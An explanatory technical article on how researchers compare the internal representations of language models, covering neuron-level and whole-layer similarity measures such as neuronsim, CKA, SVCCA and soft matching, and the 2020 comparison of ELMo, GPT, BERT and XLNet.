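# Similar representations, different neurons: comparing the insides of language models

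## Layers, units and the question of what two models share

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words. It turns each word in a sentence into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which its successive layers rewrite many times. Two models that different teams trained separately end up with different numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, ask how much the two sets of numbers have in common.

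Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared ten models from four families in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*. They found that whole layers of different models arrange the same words in rather similar ways, but that most individual neurons in one model lack a close counterpart in another.

### One word, many vectors

Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe store one fixed vector for each word. Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, illustrate the drawback with "bank", which has the same vector in "bank account" and "bank of the river". A contextualised language model instead computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, using the words around it.

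In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) compared the nearest neighbours of the word "play" in GloVe and in ELMo, their own contextualised model. In GloVe, the neighbours are words like "playing", "game" and "football", which mostly reflect the sporting sense. In ELMo, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about baseball was "play" in another sentence about baseball, and the nearest neighbour of a Broadway "play" came from a sentence about actors.

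Layers within one model also differ. When Peters and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify parts of speech from ELMo's vectors, the first layer did slightly better than the second (97.3% against 96.8%). The second layer was better for distinguishing the senses of a word, scoring 69.0 against the first layer's 67.4. These small gaps are one reason researchers compare models layer by layer.

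### The four families

ELMo is a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time and carries a running state forward. One half reads from left to right and predicts the next word, while the other reads from right to left and predicts the previous one. ELMo then joins the two halves' vectors end to end.

The other three families are transformers, in which an operation called attention lets the vector at one position draw directly on the vectors at others. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) introduced GPT, which predicts the next word and lets each position draw only on positions to its left. The sentences "I walked to the bank to pay in a cheque" and "I walked to the bank to fish" are identical up to and including "bank", so a left-to-right model gives "bank" the same vector in both.

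Unlike GPT, which uses only the preceding text, BERT uses the context on both sides of a word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the word pieces in each training text, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals. They deliberately made the smaller version, BERT-base, the same size as GPT, and the two architectures are nearly identical apart from which positions each word piece can attend to.

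Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, objected that BERT's mask symbol never appears when people later use the model, and that BERT predicts the hidden words as if they were independent of one another. XLNet keeps the words in their normal order but predicts them in a random order. A four-word sentence allows 24 such orders. If the order is 3, 1, 4, 2, the model predicts word 1 from word 3 alone, then word 4 from words 3 and 1, then word 2 from all the others. Over many random orders, it learns to use context from both sides without masking.

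These families also differ in their training text. ELMo learned from about 30 million separate sentences, GPT from BooksCorpus, a collection of some 7,000 unpublished books, and BERT from BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia. Some of the agreement between GPT and BERT could therefore come from the text they share, while a disagreement between families is hard to attribute to any one cause. To isolate a cause, researchers need models that differ in only one respect, such as the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including its starting weights.

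### A layer as a table

To compare two models, a researcher runs the same text through both and records the vector that a chosen layer produces for each word. The record is a table. Devlin, in *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives made-up vectors for "bank" that show what two of its rows might look like:

| Word in its context | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | … |
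|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" in "open a bank account" | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.6 | … |
| "bank" in "on the river bank" | −1.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | … |

Each row of the table is a *layer representation*, the vector for one word in its context after a given layer. Each column holds the values of one *unit*, a single coordinate of that vector, across the whole text. With W words of text and N units in the layer, the table has W rows and N columns. Wu and colleagues used part of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English. When a model split a word into pieces, they kept only the last piece's vector, so that every word has one row in every model's table.

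The rows of two such tables correspond because they stand for the same words, but the columns, which stand for units, have no built-in correspondence. GPT has 768 columns and the larger BERT has 1,024. Even when two models have the same width, unit 5 in one shares only its number with unit 5 in the other, so researchers have to search for any correspondence between units.

There are two ways to compare the tables. A *neuron-level similarity* matches each column of one table with the column of the other that rises and falls most closely with it. A *whole-layer similarity* uses all the columns together, without matching individual ones, and measures roughly whether words that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

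Two models can look similar on whole-layer scores but different on neuron-level scores. As an analogy, turning a paper map thirty degrees on a desk changes each town's distance from the desk's left and bottom edges, but not the distances between towns. Many whole-layer scores depend only on distances like those between towns, while neuron-level scores depend on distances like those from the edges.

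### Two things that go by the name of neuron

Papers in this field use "neuron" for two different sets of numbers inside a transformer, and confusing them leads to apparent contradictions between studies.

A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. Each block takes in one vector *x* per word and does the following, leaving aside some steps that rescale the numbers:

1. Attention gathers information from other positions in the text, and the block adds the result to *x*. Call the sum *a*.
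2. A feed-forward network, also known as an MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies *a* by a matrix to get a longer vector and passes every number in that vector through a nonlinear function *f*: *n* = *f*(*W*₁*a*).
3. A second matrix brings *n* back to the original length, and the block adds the result to *a*. The output is *a* + *W*₂*n*, which goes on to the next block.

Each block reads from and adds to a vector called the *residual stream*. Its coordinates are units as the table above uses the term. The numbers in *n*, measured after the nonlinear function, are *MLP neurons*. In GPT and BERT-base, the residual stream has 768 units and each block has 3,072 MLP neurons. In the larger BERT, the figures are 1,024 and 4,096.

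There is a theoretical reason to expect the two to behave differently. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine applying an invertible linear map to a model's word vectors and putting the inverse of that map into the weights that read them. The model's outputs would stay the same, but every coordinate would mean something else, so nothing in the architecture singles out the original coordinates. This fails for MLP neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and mixing the numbers beforehand changes the output. Elhage and colleagues say that MLP neurons form a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from arbitrary directions. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for such axes and give the residual stream as an example of a space without them.

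Real transformers don't fit this argument exactly. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out that some operations on the residual stream act coordinate by coordinate, and that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, may also push features towards the existing axes. So whether residual-stream units are special is partly an empirical question.

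Wu and colleagues, like de Varda and colleagues, use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of a layer's output. Wu and colleagues had little choice in their 2020 study, because one of the models they compared, ELMo, has no transformer blocks and so no MLP neurons. Several later studies looked for matching MLP neurons instead. A failure to match residual-stream units is weaker evidence against shared neurons than a failure to match MLP neurons would be, because theory gives less reason to expect residual-stream units to match.

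### One neuron per concept, or many

The interest in single neurons goes back to an older debate about how a network could store concepts. Wu and colleagues follow a 1984 report by Geoffrey Hinton in defining a *localist* representation as one that uses a single computing element for each thing it represents. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a *distributed* representation, where a pattern of activity across many elements represents each thing and every element helps represent many things.

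Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a localist network, this changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit and leaves the gorilla unit as it was, unless some extra mechanism transfers the change. In a distributed network, the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, so changing the connections of one also shifts the other, and the network will tend to represent gorillas as liking onions too. The localist network is easier to interpret, however, because each dedicated unit serves as what Hinton and colleagues call a "handle", which helps the network's builder know what its parts stand for. They also warn that this understanding can be illusory if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

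A localist language model encodes particular properties of language in single units. This is hard to test directly because the result depends on which properties the tester checks. A unit that seems to mix several grammatical categories might exactly match a property that nobody thought to list. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models. If two models both encode particular properties in single units, the activations of those units should correlate across the models, whatever the properties are. A distributed code could also produce matching units, but only if both models happened to spread the information in the same way, which Wu and colleagues consider far less likely. A high neuron-level score therefore suggests that information is localised but doesn't prove it.

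Whether models share neurons matters for interpretability because it determines how widely a description of one neuron applies. De Varda and colleagues cite reports of single neurons, or small sets of them, that specialise in punctuation, subject-verb agreement or sentiment. If the same neuron recurs in other models, researchers can reuse its description, and the neuron probably reflects something about language or about how networks learn it. If it does not recur, the description may still be true and useful for the original model, but researchers have to study the next model from scratch.

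De Varda and colleagues conclude that if a model's axes were entirely arbitrary, studying single units would reveal no more than studying a random direction. They also separate the claim that an axis recurs across models from the claim that it matches a property people can name. Neither implies the other, since two models could share a unit that nobody can interpret, and one model could have a clear unit for past tense that no other model has.

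### Three separate questions

"Do these models represent language in the same way?" is at least three questions.

- **Do their layers agree?** The answer depends on how closely one looks and at which texts. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (a different Wu from the 2020 study), found strong agreement on the broad layout of sentences and much weaker agreement on which sentences are close neighbours. Depth matters as well. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) brings five models into a common space by rotation alone, but only at the final layer and not in the middle ones.
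- **Do their single units agree?** Here the result depends on what counts as a match and on which set of neurons is under study. It also depends on the baseline, since in a layer with hundreds of units the best of many candidates will correlate to some degree by luck. De Varda and colleagues found that the units of language models match across models slightly but consistently better than randomly rotated axes do.
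- **Do the models compute alike?** Neither kind of agreement settles this. Wu and colleagues leave it to future work whether a high similarity score means that two models converged on a similar solution.

Two models can compute the same thing even if their tables differ, and their tables can match even if they compute different things. The scrambled model that Elhage and colleagues describe computes exactly what the original does, yet its units need not match the original's. Two models could also hold the same information about a word in the same arrangement, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural, while only one of them uses it to choose the verb. Their tables would look alike because they record which vectors are present, but not what later layers do with them. To find that out, researchers have to switch a unit off or change its value and watch what happens to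 the model's output.

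## How similarity between layers is measured

A similarity measure takes two tables with the same words in their rows and returns one number. The columns of the two tables have no built-in correspondence, so every measure has to ignore some differences between the tables. When measures give different results, it is usually because they ignore different kinds of differences.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than thirty measures and make this choice explicit. A researcher first decides which changes to a layer would leave it equivalent for the purpose at hand, then picks a measure whose score those changes do not affect. Such a measure is *invariant* to the changes. Three kinds of change matter most here:

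- A *permutation* puts the units in a different order.
- A *rotation* replaces the axes with new ones and keeps all distances between words the same. Reflections count as rotations in this sense.
- An *invertible linear map* replaces the units with any mixtures of them from which the originals can still be recovered. It can stretch some directions and shrink others, so distances change.

Every permutation is a rotation, and every rotation is an invertible linear map. Most measures are also unaffected by adding a constant to a unit's values or multiplying the whole table by a single factor.

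No similarity measure suits every purpose. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Counting two sets of these vectors as equivalent because one is a rotation of the other would ignore those meanings.

In the formulas below, *X* is the table for one layer, with *W* words and *p* units, and *Y* is the table for the other, with the same *W* words and *q* units. The columns of *X* are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, each with its mean subtracted. The symbol *ρ* stands for the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two columns rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The size of a table or column, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

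### A layer and its rotated copy

The measures give different results when, for example, layer *X* has two uncorrelated units with equal variance and layer *Y* is *X* rotated by 45 degrees.

| Word | *X*, unit 1 | *X*, unit 2 | *Y*, unit 1 | *Y*, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Each unit of *Y* is a mixture of both units of *X*: *y*₁ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and *y*₂ = (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/√2. The distances between words are the same in both layers. A and B are 2 apart, and A and D are 2.83 apart. The two layers therefore hold the same information in the same arrangement and differ only in their axes.

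### Matching units one by one

Wu and colleagues call their neuron-level score *neuronsim*. For each unit of *X* it takes the unit of *Y* with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, and then averages over the units of *X*:

neuronsim(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*p*) Σₖ maxⱼ |*ρ*(*x*ₖ, *y*ⱼ)|

The appendix to their paper shows the maximum taken over layers. This is a slip, since the main text describes a search over the units of one other layer.

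In the example, every unit of *X* has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit of *Y*, so neuronsim is 0.71. This is the lowest score any rotation can produce for two units. A 90-degree rotation would instead give a score of 1, because each new axis would lie along an old one, though one would point the opposite way.

The drop is much larger in a layer of realistic width. Suppose *X* has 768 uncorrelated units of equal variance and *Y* is a random rotation of it. Each unit of *Y* mixes all 768 units of *X*, and its squared correlations with them add up to 1. A typical correlation is therefore about 1/√768, or 0.036. The largest of 768 such values is roughly 3.4 times as big, so neuronsim is about 0.12. The exact figure would differ in real layers, whose units are correlated and have unequal variances, but two layers that are identical apart from their axes can still score near the bottom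 of the scale.

Another weakness of neuronsim is that it can match several units of *X* to the same unit of *Y*. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, demonstrate the problem with a nearly identical score that keeps the sign of the correlation. They take two networks of three units each that have nothing in common, and a third network of six units that contains copies of all the others. Both small networks score a perfect 1 against the large one but 0 against each other. A wide layer offers more possible matches and so tends to look similar to everything, which matters when researchers compare GPT's 768 units with the 1,024 of the larger BERT. The score also depends on the direction of the comparison, because it ignores units of *Y* that are not matched to any unit of *X*.

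One remedy is to insist on a strict pairing, in which each unit has exactly one partner. That works only if the layers have equal width. Khosla and Williams extend it to unequal widths with *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Each unit of *X* has 1/*p* of a load to send, each unit of *Y* must receive 1/*q*, and sending goods between two units costs the squared distance between their columns. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from unit *i* to unit *j*, the *soft matching distance* is

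*d*(*X*, *Y*) = √( min Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖² )

where the minimum runs over all shipping plans that empty every supplier and satisfy every customer. With equal widths the cheapest plan need not split a load, and the result is the strict pairing again, apart from a constant factor. Trying every pairing of 768 units is hopeless, but standard algorithms find the cheapest plan efficiently.

A companion score replaces the cost with the correlation and takes the highest average that any plan achieves. In the six-unit case the score is 0.5, because only half of the large network has a counterpart in each small one. The score is the same in both directions. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if *X* is close to *Z* and *Z* is close to *Y*, then *X* cannot be far from *Y*.

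The soft matching score for the 45-degree example is 0.71, the same as neuronsim. For the 90-degree turn, neuronsim is 1 but soft matching is 0, because soft matching treats a unit with its sign flipped as a mismatch. This makes sense for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function treats positive and negative inputs differently. For residual-stream units, theory gives less reason to expect the sign to be meaningful, so soft matching could miss a real match.

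Khosla and Williams also tried the measure on brain data, comparing four image-recognition networks with scans of three visual pathways in four people viewing 1,000 pictures. Linear regression from network to brain ranked the networks and pathways much the same, but with soft matching, all four networks fitted the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects, better than the other two. Neuroscientists expected this result, but it is only modest support for the measure because nobody knows independently what the right answer is.

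### Rebuilding one unit from a whole layer

A property might sit in a single unit of one model and be spread over many units of another. Neuronsim would miss this. Wu and colleagues therefore define *mixedsim*, which predicts each unit of *X* from all the units of *Y* at once by linear regression. If *x̂*ₖ is the best prediction of *x*ₖ, then

mixedsim(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*p*) Σₖ ‖*x̂*ₖ‖ / ‖*x*ₖ‖

The ratio is the square root of the share of variance that the regression explains, so a score of 0.9 means the regression explains about 81% of the variance. In the rotation example, mixedsim is exactly 1, because *x*₁ = (*y*₁ − *y*₂)/√2 and a similar formula recovers *x*₂.

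Mixedsim stays the same under any invertible linear map of *Y*, because the regression can undo it, but it can change when *X* is rotated. For example, if *X* has two units and *Y* predicts one perfectly and the other not at all, mixedsim is 0.5. Rotating *X* by 45 degrees lets *Y* predict half the variance of each new unit, so each unit scores 0.71 and mixedsim rises to 0.71.

The regression also needs far more words than units. With *q* units and *W* words, it explains roughly *q*/*W* of a unit's variance by chance, and if *q* reaches *W* it can fit almost anything. Wu and Khosla guard against this in their own regressions by fitting the map on one set of texts and scoring it on another.

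### Measures that ignore rotation

The most direct way to disregard rotation is to find the best one and apply it. *Procrustes distance* does this after scaling both tables to size 1:

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

where *Q* runs over all rotations. A distance of 0 means that the two clouds of words have exactly the same shape, as in the 45-degree example. Written this way, the formula needs layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams give an equivalent form that works for any widths: *d*² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗. Here *X*ᵀ*Y* is the table of products between every unit of *X* and every unit of *Y*, and ‖·‖∗ adds up its singular values, the strengths of the separate directions along which the two layers vary together.

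*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, avoids looking for a rotation at all. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Its linear version is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ )

The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, so units don't need to be matched one to one. In the example, *X*ᵀ*Y* has four entries of 2.83 or −2.83, whose squares add up to 32. Both *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* have size √32, so CKA is 32/32 = 1. CKA is also 1 for the random rotation of 768 units, where neuronsim falls to 0.12.

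The same number can also be calculated from the similarities between words. The table *XX*ᵀ has one row and one column per word, and each entry is the product of two words' vectors, which serves as a measure of their similarity. Kornblith and colleagues show that ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² equals the sum of the products of matching entries in *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two layers' similarity tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. This also shows why rotation has no effect. If *Y* = *XQ*, then *YY*ᵀ = *XQQ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ, because a rotation followed by its reverse does nothing.

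A few directions with very high variance can dominate CKA. Suppose two layers each have ten directions, one with ten times the variance of each of the others, and share only that one. CKA is then 100/109, or 0.92, though the other nine directions are unrelated. Procrustes adds the singular values without squaring them, so its overlap, ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗ for tables scaled to size 1, is 10/19, or 0.53. Whether 0.92 is misleading depends on whether the high-variance direction carries what the researcher cares about.

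*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each layer and correlates the two lists:

RSA(*X*, *Y*) = *ρ*ₛ( distances in *X*, distances in *Y* )

Here *ρ*ₛ is the Spearman correlation, which compares only how the pairs rank from closest to farthest. A thousand sentences give 499,500 pairs. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is, under certain conditions, equivalent to a form of RSA that first adjusts for correlations among the distances.

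Whether rotation affects RSA depends on the distance used, as Klabunde and colleagues note. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distance, but Wu and Khosla, like many neuroscientists, use one minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' vectors. Computing this correlation involves subtracting each vector's average over its units, which depends on the axes. In the example, word A has the vector (1, 1) in *X*. Subtracting its average leaves (0, 0), whose correlation with any other vector is undefined. After the rotation, the vector is (1.41, 0), and subtracting its average leaves (0.71, −0.71), for which the correlation is well defined. With hundreds of units the effect will often be small, but RSA in this form is not strictly invariant to rotation.

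Since most pairs in a varied set of sentences are far apart, RSA mainly reflects the broad layout. *Mutual k-nearest neighbours* looks at the other end of the scale. For each input it finds the *k* closest others in each layer and counts how many appear in both lists:

mutual *k*-NN(*X*, *Y*) = average over inputs of (number of neighbours in both lists) / *k*

If each list has 10 neighbours (*k* = 10) and five of them appear in both lists, the input scores 0.5. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, which here gives 5/15, or 0.33. Rotation doesn't change either score if the researcher picks neighbours by Euclidean distance or by the angle between vectors.

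Wu and Khosla use invented data to show that the broad layout can change while the neighbourhoods stay the same, and vice versa. They placed 20 points in five groups. When they moved the groups around but kept the arrangement inside each one, RSA fell to 0.14, although each point's three nearest neighbours had not changed. Shuffling the points within each group instead gave an RSA of 0.93. They also warn that an RSA of 0.5 and a neighbour overlap of 0.2 don't show that models agree more on broad layout than on neighbourhoods, because the two numbers are on different scales. To make that comparison, they built a version of RSA that gives more weight to close pairs.

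### Measures based on canonical correlation

The most permissive measures rest on *canonical correlation analysis*, or CCA. It looks for a mixture of the units of *X* and a mixture of the units of *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible:

*ρ*₁ = max *ρ*(*Xa*, *Yb*)

where *a* and *b* are lists of weights. It then looks for a second pair of mixtures, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has used up the smaller layer. The average of *ρ*₁, *ρ*₂ and the rest is the score. Since CCA can choose any mixtures at all, no invertible linear map of either layer affects it. It also gives every direction the same weight. For the ten-direction layers above, the mean correlation is only 0.1.

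Equal weighting is a drawback if many low-variance directions are mostly noise. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, therefore added a filter, and their method has three steps:

1. Break each layer into uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance, and keep just enough of them to account for 99% of the total.
2. Run CCA on what remains.
3. Average the correlations: SVCCA(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *ρ*ᵢ, where *m* is the smaller number of directions kept.

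Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy problem from different starting weights. When plotted, the networks' most active neurons looked quite different, but the leading pairs of SVCCA directions were almost identical up to sign. In an image classifier, they also found that 25 such directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons of a layer, and that each useful direction was spread over several neurons. Wu and colleagues later reported similar results for language models.

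The filter keeps SVCCA from being invariant to every such map, although the paper describes it that way. If a layer has two units of equal variance and one is multiplied by 0.05, that unit then accounts for 0.25% of the variance, and the 99% cut removes it. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) states that plain CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps, whereas SVCCA is in general invariant only to rotations and uniform scaling. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild case of this in their own results, where layers that rescale their input differed slightly from the layers just before them because the rescaling changed which directions passed the cut.

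*Projection-weighted CCA*, or PWCCA, which Ari Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the correlations but averages them with weights:

PWCCA(*X*, *Y*) = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*ρ*ᵢ / Σᵢ *α*ᵢ, with *α*ᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨*h*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ⟩|

Here *h*ᵢ is the *i*-th mixture from layer *X*, and its weight is the sum of its overlaps with the original units, taken as absolute values, so directions that the layer's units express strongly count for more. Because the weights come from *X* alone, exchanging the layers can change the result. The weights also depend on the axes, since a sum of absolute values changes under rotation. Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive even to the order of the units, but this cannot be right for the formula they print, because a sum is the same in any order. Wu and colleagues compute PWCCA from the correlations that remain after the SVCCA filter, so the 99% cut also applies to their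 version.

All these canonical-correlation scores are 1 in the rotation example. Wu and colleagues used SVCCA, PWCCA and linear CKA as their whole-layer scores, and adapted some of these formulas to attention weights.

### How much a measure should ignore

Raghu and colleagues wanted their similarity measure to ignore every invertible linear map because the next layer's weights can undo any such map, as in the scrambled model that Elhage and colleagues describe. Two layers that differ only by such a map therefore make the same information available to the rest of the network.

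Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. For example, with two words and two units, suppose layer *X* gives the words the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), while layer *Y* gives them (3, 1) and (2, 5). The matrix whose rows are (3, 1) and (2, 5) is invertible and maps the first pair to the second, so the measure must treat *X* and *Y* as equivalent. The same would be true of any other two vectors in *Y*, as long as neither was a multiple of the other.

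The general proof works the same way. If *X* and *Y* each have *W* linearly independent rows and at least *W* columns, rows can be added to both to make square, invertible tables *X*′ and *Y*′. The matrix *A* = *X*′⁻¹*Y*′ then turns *X* into *Y*, so *X* and *Y* have the same score against any third layer *Z*. Rotation-invariant measures avoid this problem because rotations preserve distances, so no rotation can turn one set of vectors into another with different distances, however many units there are.

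For language models, the risk depends on the size of the test set. Kornblith and colleagues compared translation models on 75,804 word pieces, far more than the number of units in any layer. But a study that used one vector per sentence, with 3,000 sentences and the 4,096 MLP neurons in a block of the larger BERT, would have too few inputs for regression or CCA to give a meaningful score. Even when inputs slightly outnumber units, scores may be too high, because these methods can find strong correlations in noise. CKA has a smaller version of this problem, and Klabunde and colleagues cite work that recommends a corrected estimate of CKA when there are few inputs.

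Kornblith and colleagues also object that training does not treat all linear versions of a layer alike. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its input varies most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns. The researchers found that image networks trained from different starting weights have similar high-variance directions, which suggests that the relative sizes of directions are a real common feature and that a similarity measure should take them into account. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales each unit, is an invertible linear map that changes how a network behaves.

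Kornblith and colleagues show that a similarity measure that ignores both rotations and the scale of each unit must also ignore every other invertible linear map. This is because any invertible linear map is a rotation, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, a good measure should rate the same layer in another copy as the most similar. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, PWCCA 11.1%, and SVCCA 9.9%, or 15.1% when SVCCA averaged squared correlations.

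This is the result usually cited in favour of CKA, but it doesn't carry over to transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformer encoders with 12 sublayers each, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. With vectors taken from the residual stream after each sublayer, linear CKA found the corresponding sublayer 73.6% of the time, PWCCA 87.0%, and CCA with squared correlations 95.2%. A nonlinear version of CKA that gives more weight to close pairs reached 98.1% at its best setting. Linear CKA also revealed a pattern that CCA could not, an alternation between attention and feed-forward sublayers that shows up only in the relative scale of the units. For language models, the preference for linear CKA rests more on the theoretical argument than on how well it finds corresponding layers.

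Khosla and Williams ask whether even ignoring rotation ignores too much. Kornblith and colleagues had defended ignoring rotation by noting that many networks start from random weights that favour no direction, and that in simple linear networks rotating the input makes no difference to training. Khosla and Williams reply that nonlinear functions may give real networks a privileged basis. If so, two layers will count as equivalent under a rotation-invariant measure even when one has clear, recurring neurons and the other has only mixtures of them.

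Klabunde and colleagues collected the published tests of these measures and found that none was clearly better than the others overall. They also caution that a measure that ignores too many differences can give a high similarity score to layers from models that behave differently. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing which differences the measure ignores, and the table lists these for each measure. All of the measures also ignore a constant added to a unit's activations if the researcher first subtracts each unit's mean.

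| Measure | What it ignores | What a high score licenses one to say |
|---|---|---|
| neuronsim(*X*, *Y*) | Order, sign and individual scale of units | Most units of *X* have a close counterpart in *Y*, though several may have the same one |
| Soft matching (a low distance) | Order of units; overall scale, after normalising | The units of the two layers match as whole sets, in both directions |
| mixedsim(*X*, *Y*) | Any invertible linear map of *Y*; order, sign and individual scale of units in *X* | Most units of *X* are close to weighted sums of units of *Y* |
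| Procrustes (a low distance) | Rotation; overall scale, after normalising | The words form nearly the same shape in both layers |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and overall scale | The layers arrange words alike along their directions of greatest variance |
| RSA | Rotation, if the distance does; any change that keeps the order of the distances | Pairs that are far apart in one layer tend to be far apart in the other |
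| Mutual *k*-nearest neighbours | Rotation and overall scale; everything beyond the *k* closest inputs | Inputs have mostly the same close neighbours in both layers |
| Plain CCA | Any invertible linear map | The layers contain much the same information in linear form, if inputs far outnumber units |
| SVCCA | Rotation and overall scale; other linear maps only if the same directions pass the 99% cut | The directions that hold nearly all the variance are close to linear mixtures of one another |
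| PWCCA(*X*, *Y*) | Order of units and overall scale | The directions that the units of *X* express most strongly have close linear counterparts in *Y* |

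## The 2020 comparison of ELMo, BERT, GPT and XLNet

Before 2020, researchers mostly used whole-layer scores to compare closely related language models. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer recurrent model on English Wikipedia and tracked its layers through training. To estimate how high an SVCCA score could realistically go, they trained a second copy on the same text from different starting weights. The similarity between the copies rose during training but peaked near 0.64, so they did not expect any other model to score higher against theirs.

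Wu and colleagues instead compared models that differ in architecture, objective, size and training text all at once.

### Ten models and one text

| Family | Models | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | The original with two recurrent layers, a version with four, and a version with six transformer layers | Predict the next word and, separately, the previous one |
| GPT | GPT (12 layers), GPT-2 small (12) and GPT-2 medium (24) | Predict the next word |
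| BERT | Base (12) and large (24) | Recover masked words |
| XLNet | Base (12) and large (24) | Predict words in a random order |

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, had built the two extra ELMo models to see how much architecture matters when the objective stays the same. They trained every version on the 1 Billion Word Benchmark. The models predict words about equally well, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word) of 39.7 for the original, 37.5 for the four-layer version and 40.7 for the transformer version. Transformer-ELMo therefore has the same objective and training text as the original ELMo, but a transformer architecture like the other three families.

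Wu and colleagues ran all ten models on the development set of the Penn Treebank, which consists of newspaper text. They repeated the comparison on the English Web Treebank and got very similar results, so the pattern is not limited to newspaper English. They also tried averaging only the best-matching units of each layer, in case the rest were noise, but this made no major difference.

The paper presents its results as heatmaps, with every layer of every model along both axes of a square grid. The colour of each cell shows how similar two layers are. Blocks along the diagonal compare layers within one model, and the rest of the grid compares layers from different models. The paper has no table of these scores, so its findings are about which regions are brighter than others.

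### Similar layers, different units

Under neuronsim, the blocks along the diagonal are bright and the rest of the grid is dark, so the units of one layer have close counterparts in other layers of the same model, but rarely in other models. Under CKA, much of the area comparing different models is fairly bright too. SVCCA and PWCCA also show some similarity across models, though less than CKA.

Mixedsim, the regression-based score, gives the highest similarities between models. If a weighted sum of GPT's units can reproduce most of a single BERT unit's activations, the two models probably encode much of the same information about words but distribute it differently across their units.

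Mixedsim can never be lower than neuronsim for any pair of layers, because the regression can put all its weight on the single best-matching unit, so only the size of the gap is informative. Wu and colleagues also fitted and scored each regression on the same words, which raises mixedsim somewhat.

The 2020 study also did not recompute neuronsim after randomly rotating one model's representations, so the scores don't show whether units in different models matched better than arbitrary axes would. When de Varda and colleagues ran a similar check on newer models, the average match was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after rotation. The 2020 study included no two copies of one model with different random seeds, so it cannot separate the effect of architecture on neuron matching from the effect of random initialization.

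### Why layers of one model might share units

Wu and colleagues take the bright blocks under neuronsim to mean that different layers of a model have similar individual neurons. The architecture alone may produce much of this similarity. Each transformer block adds its output to the residual stream through a *skip connection*, so the value of unit 5 after a block, for example, is its value before the block plus some change.

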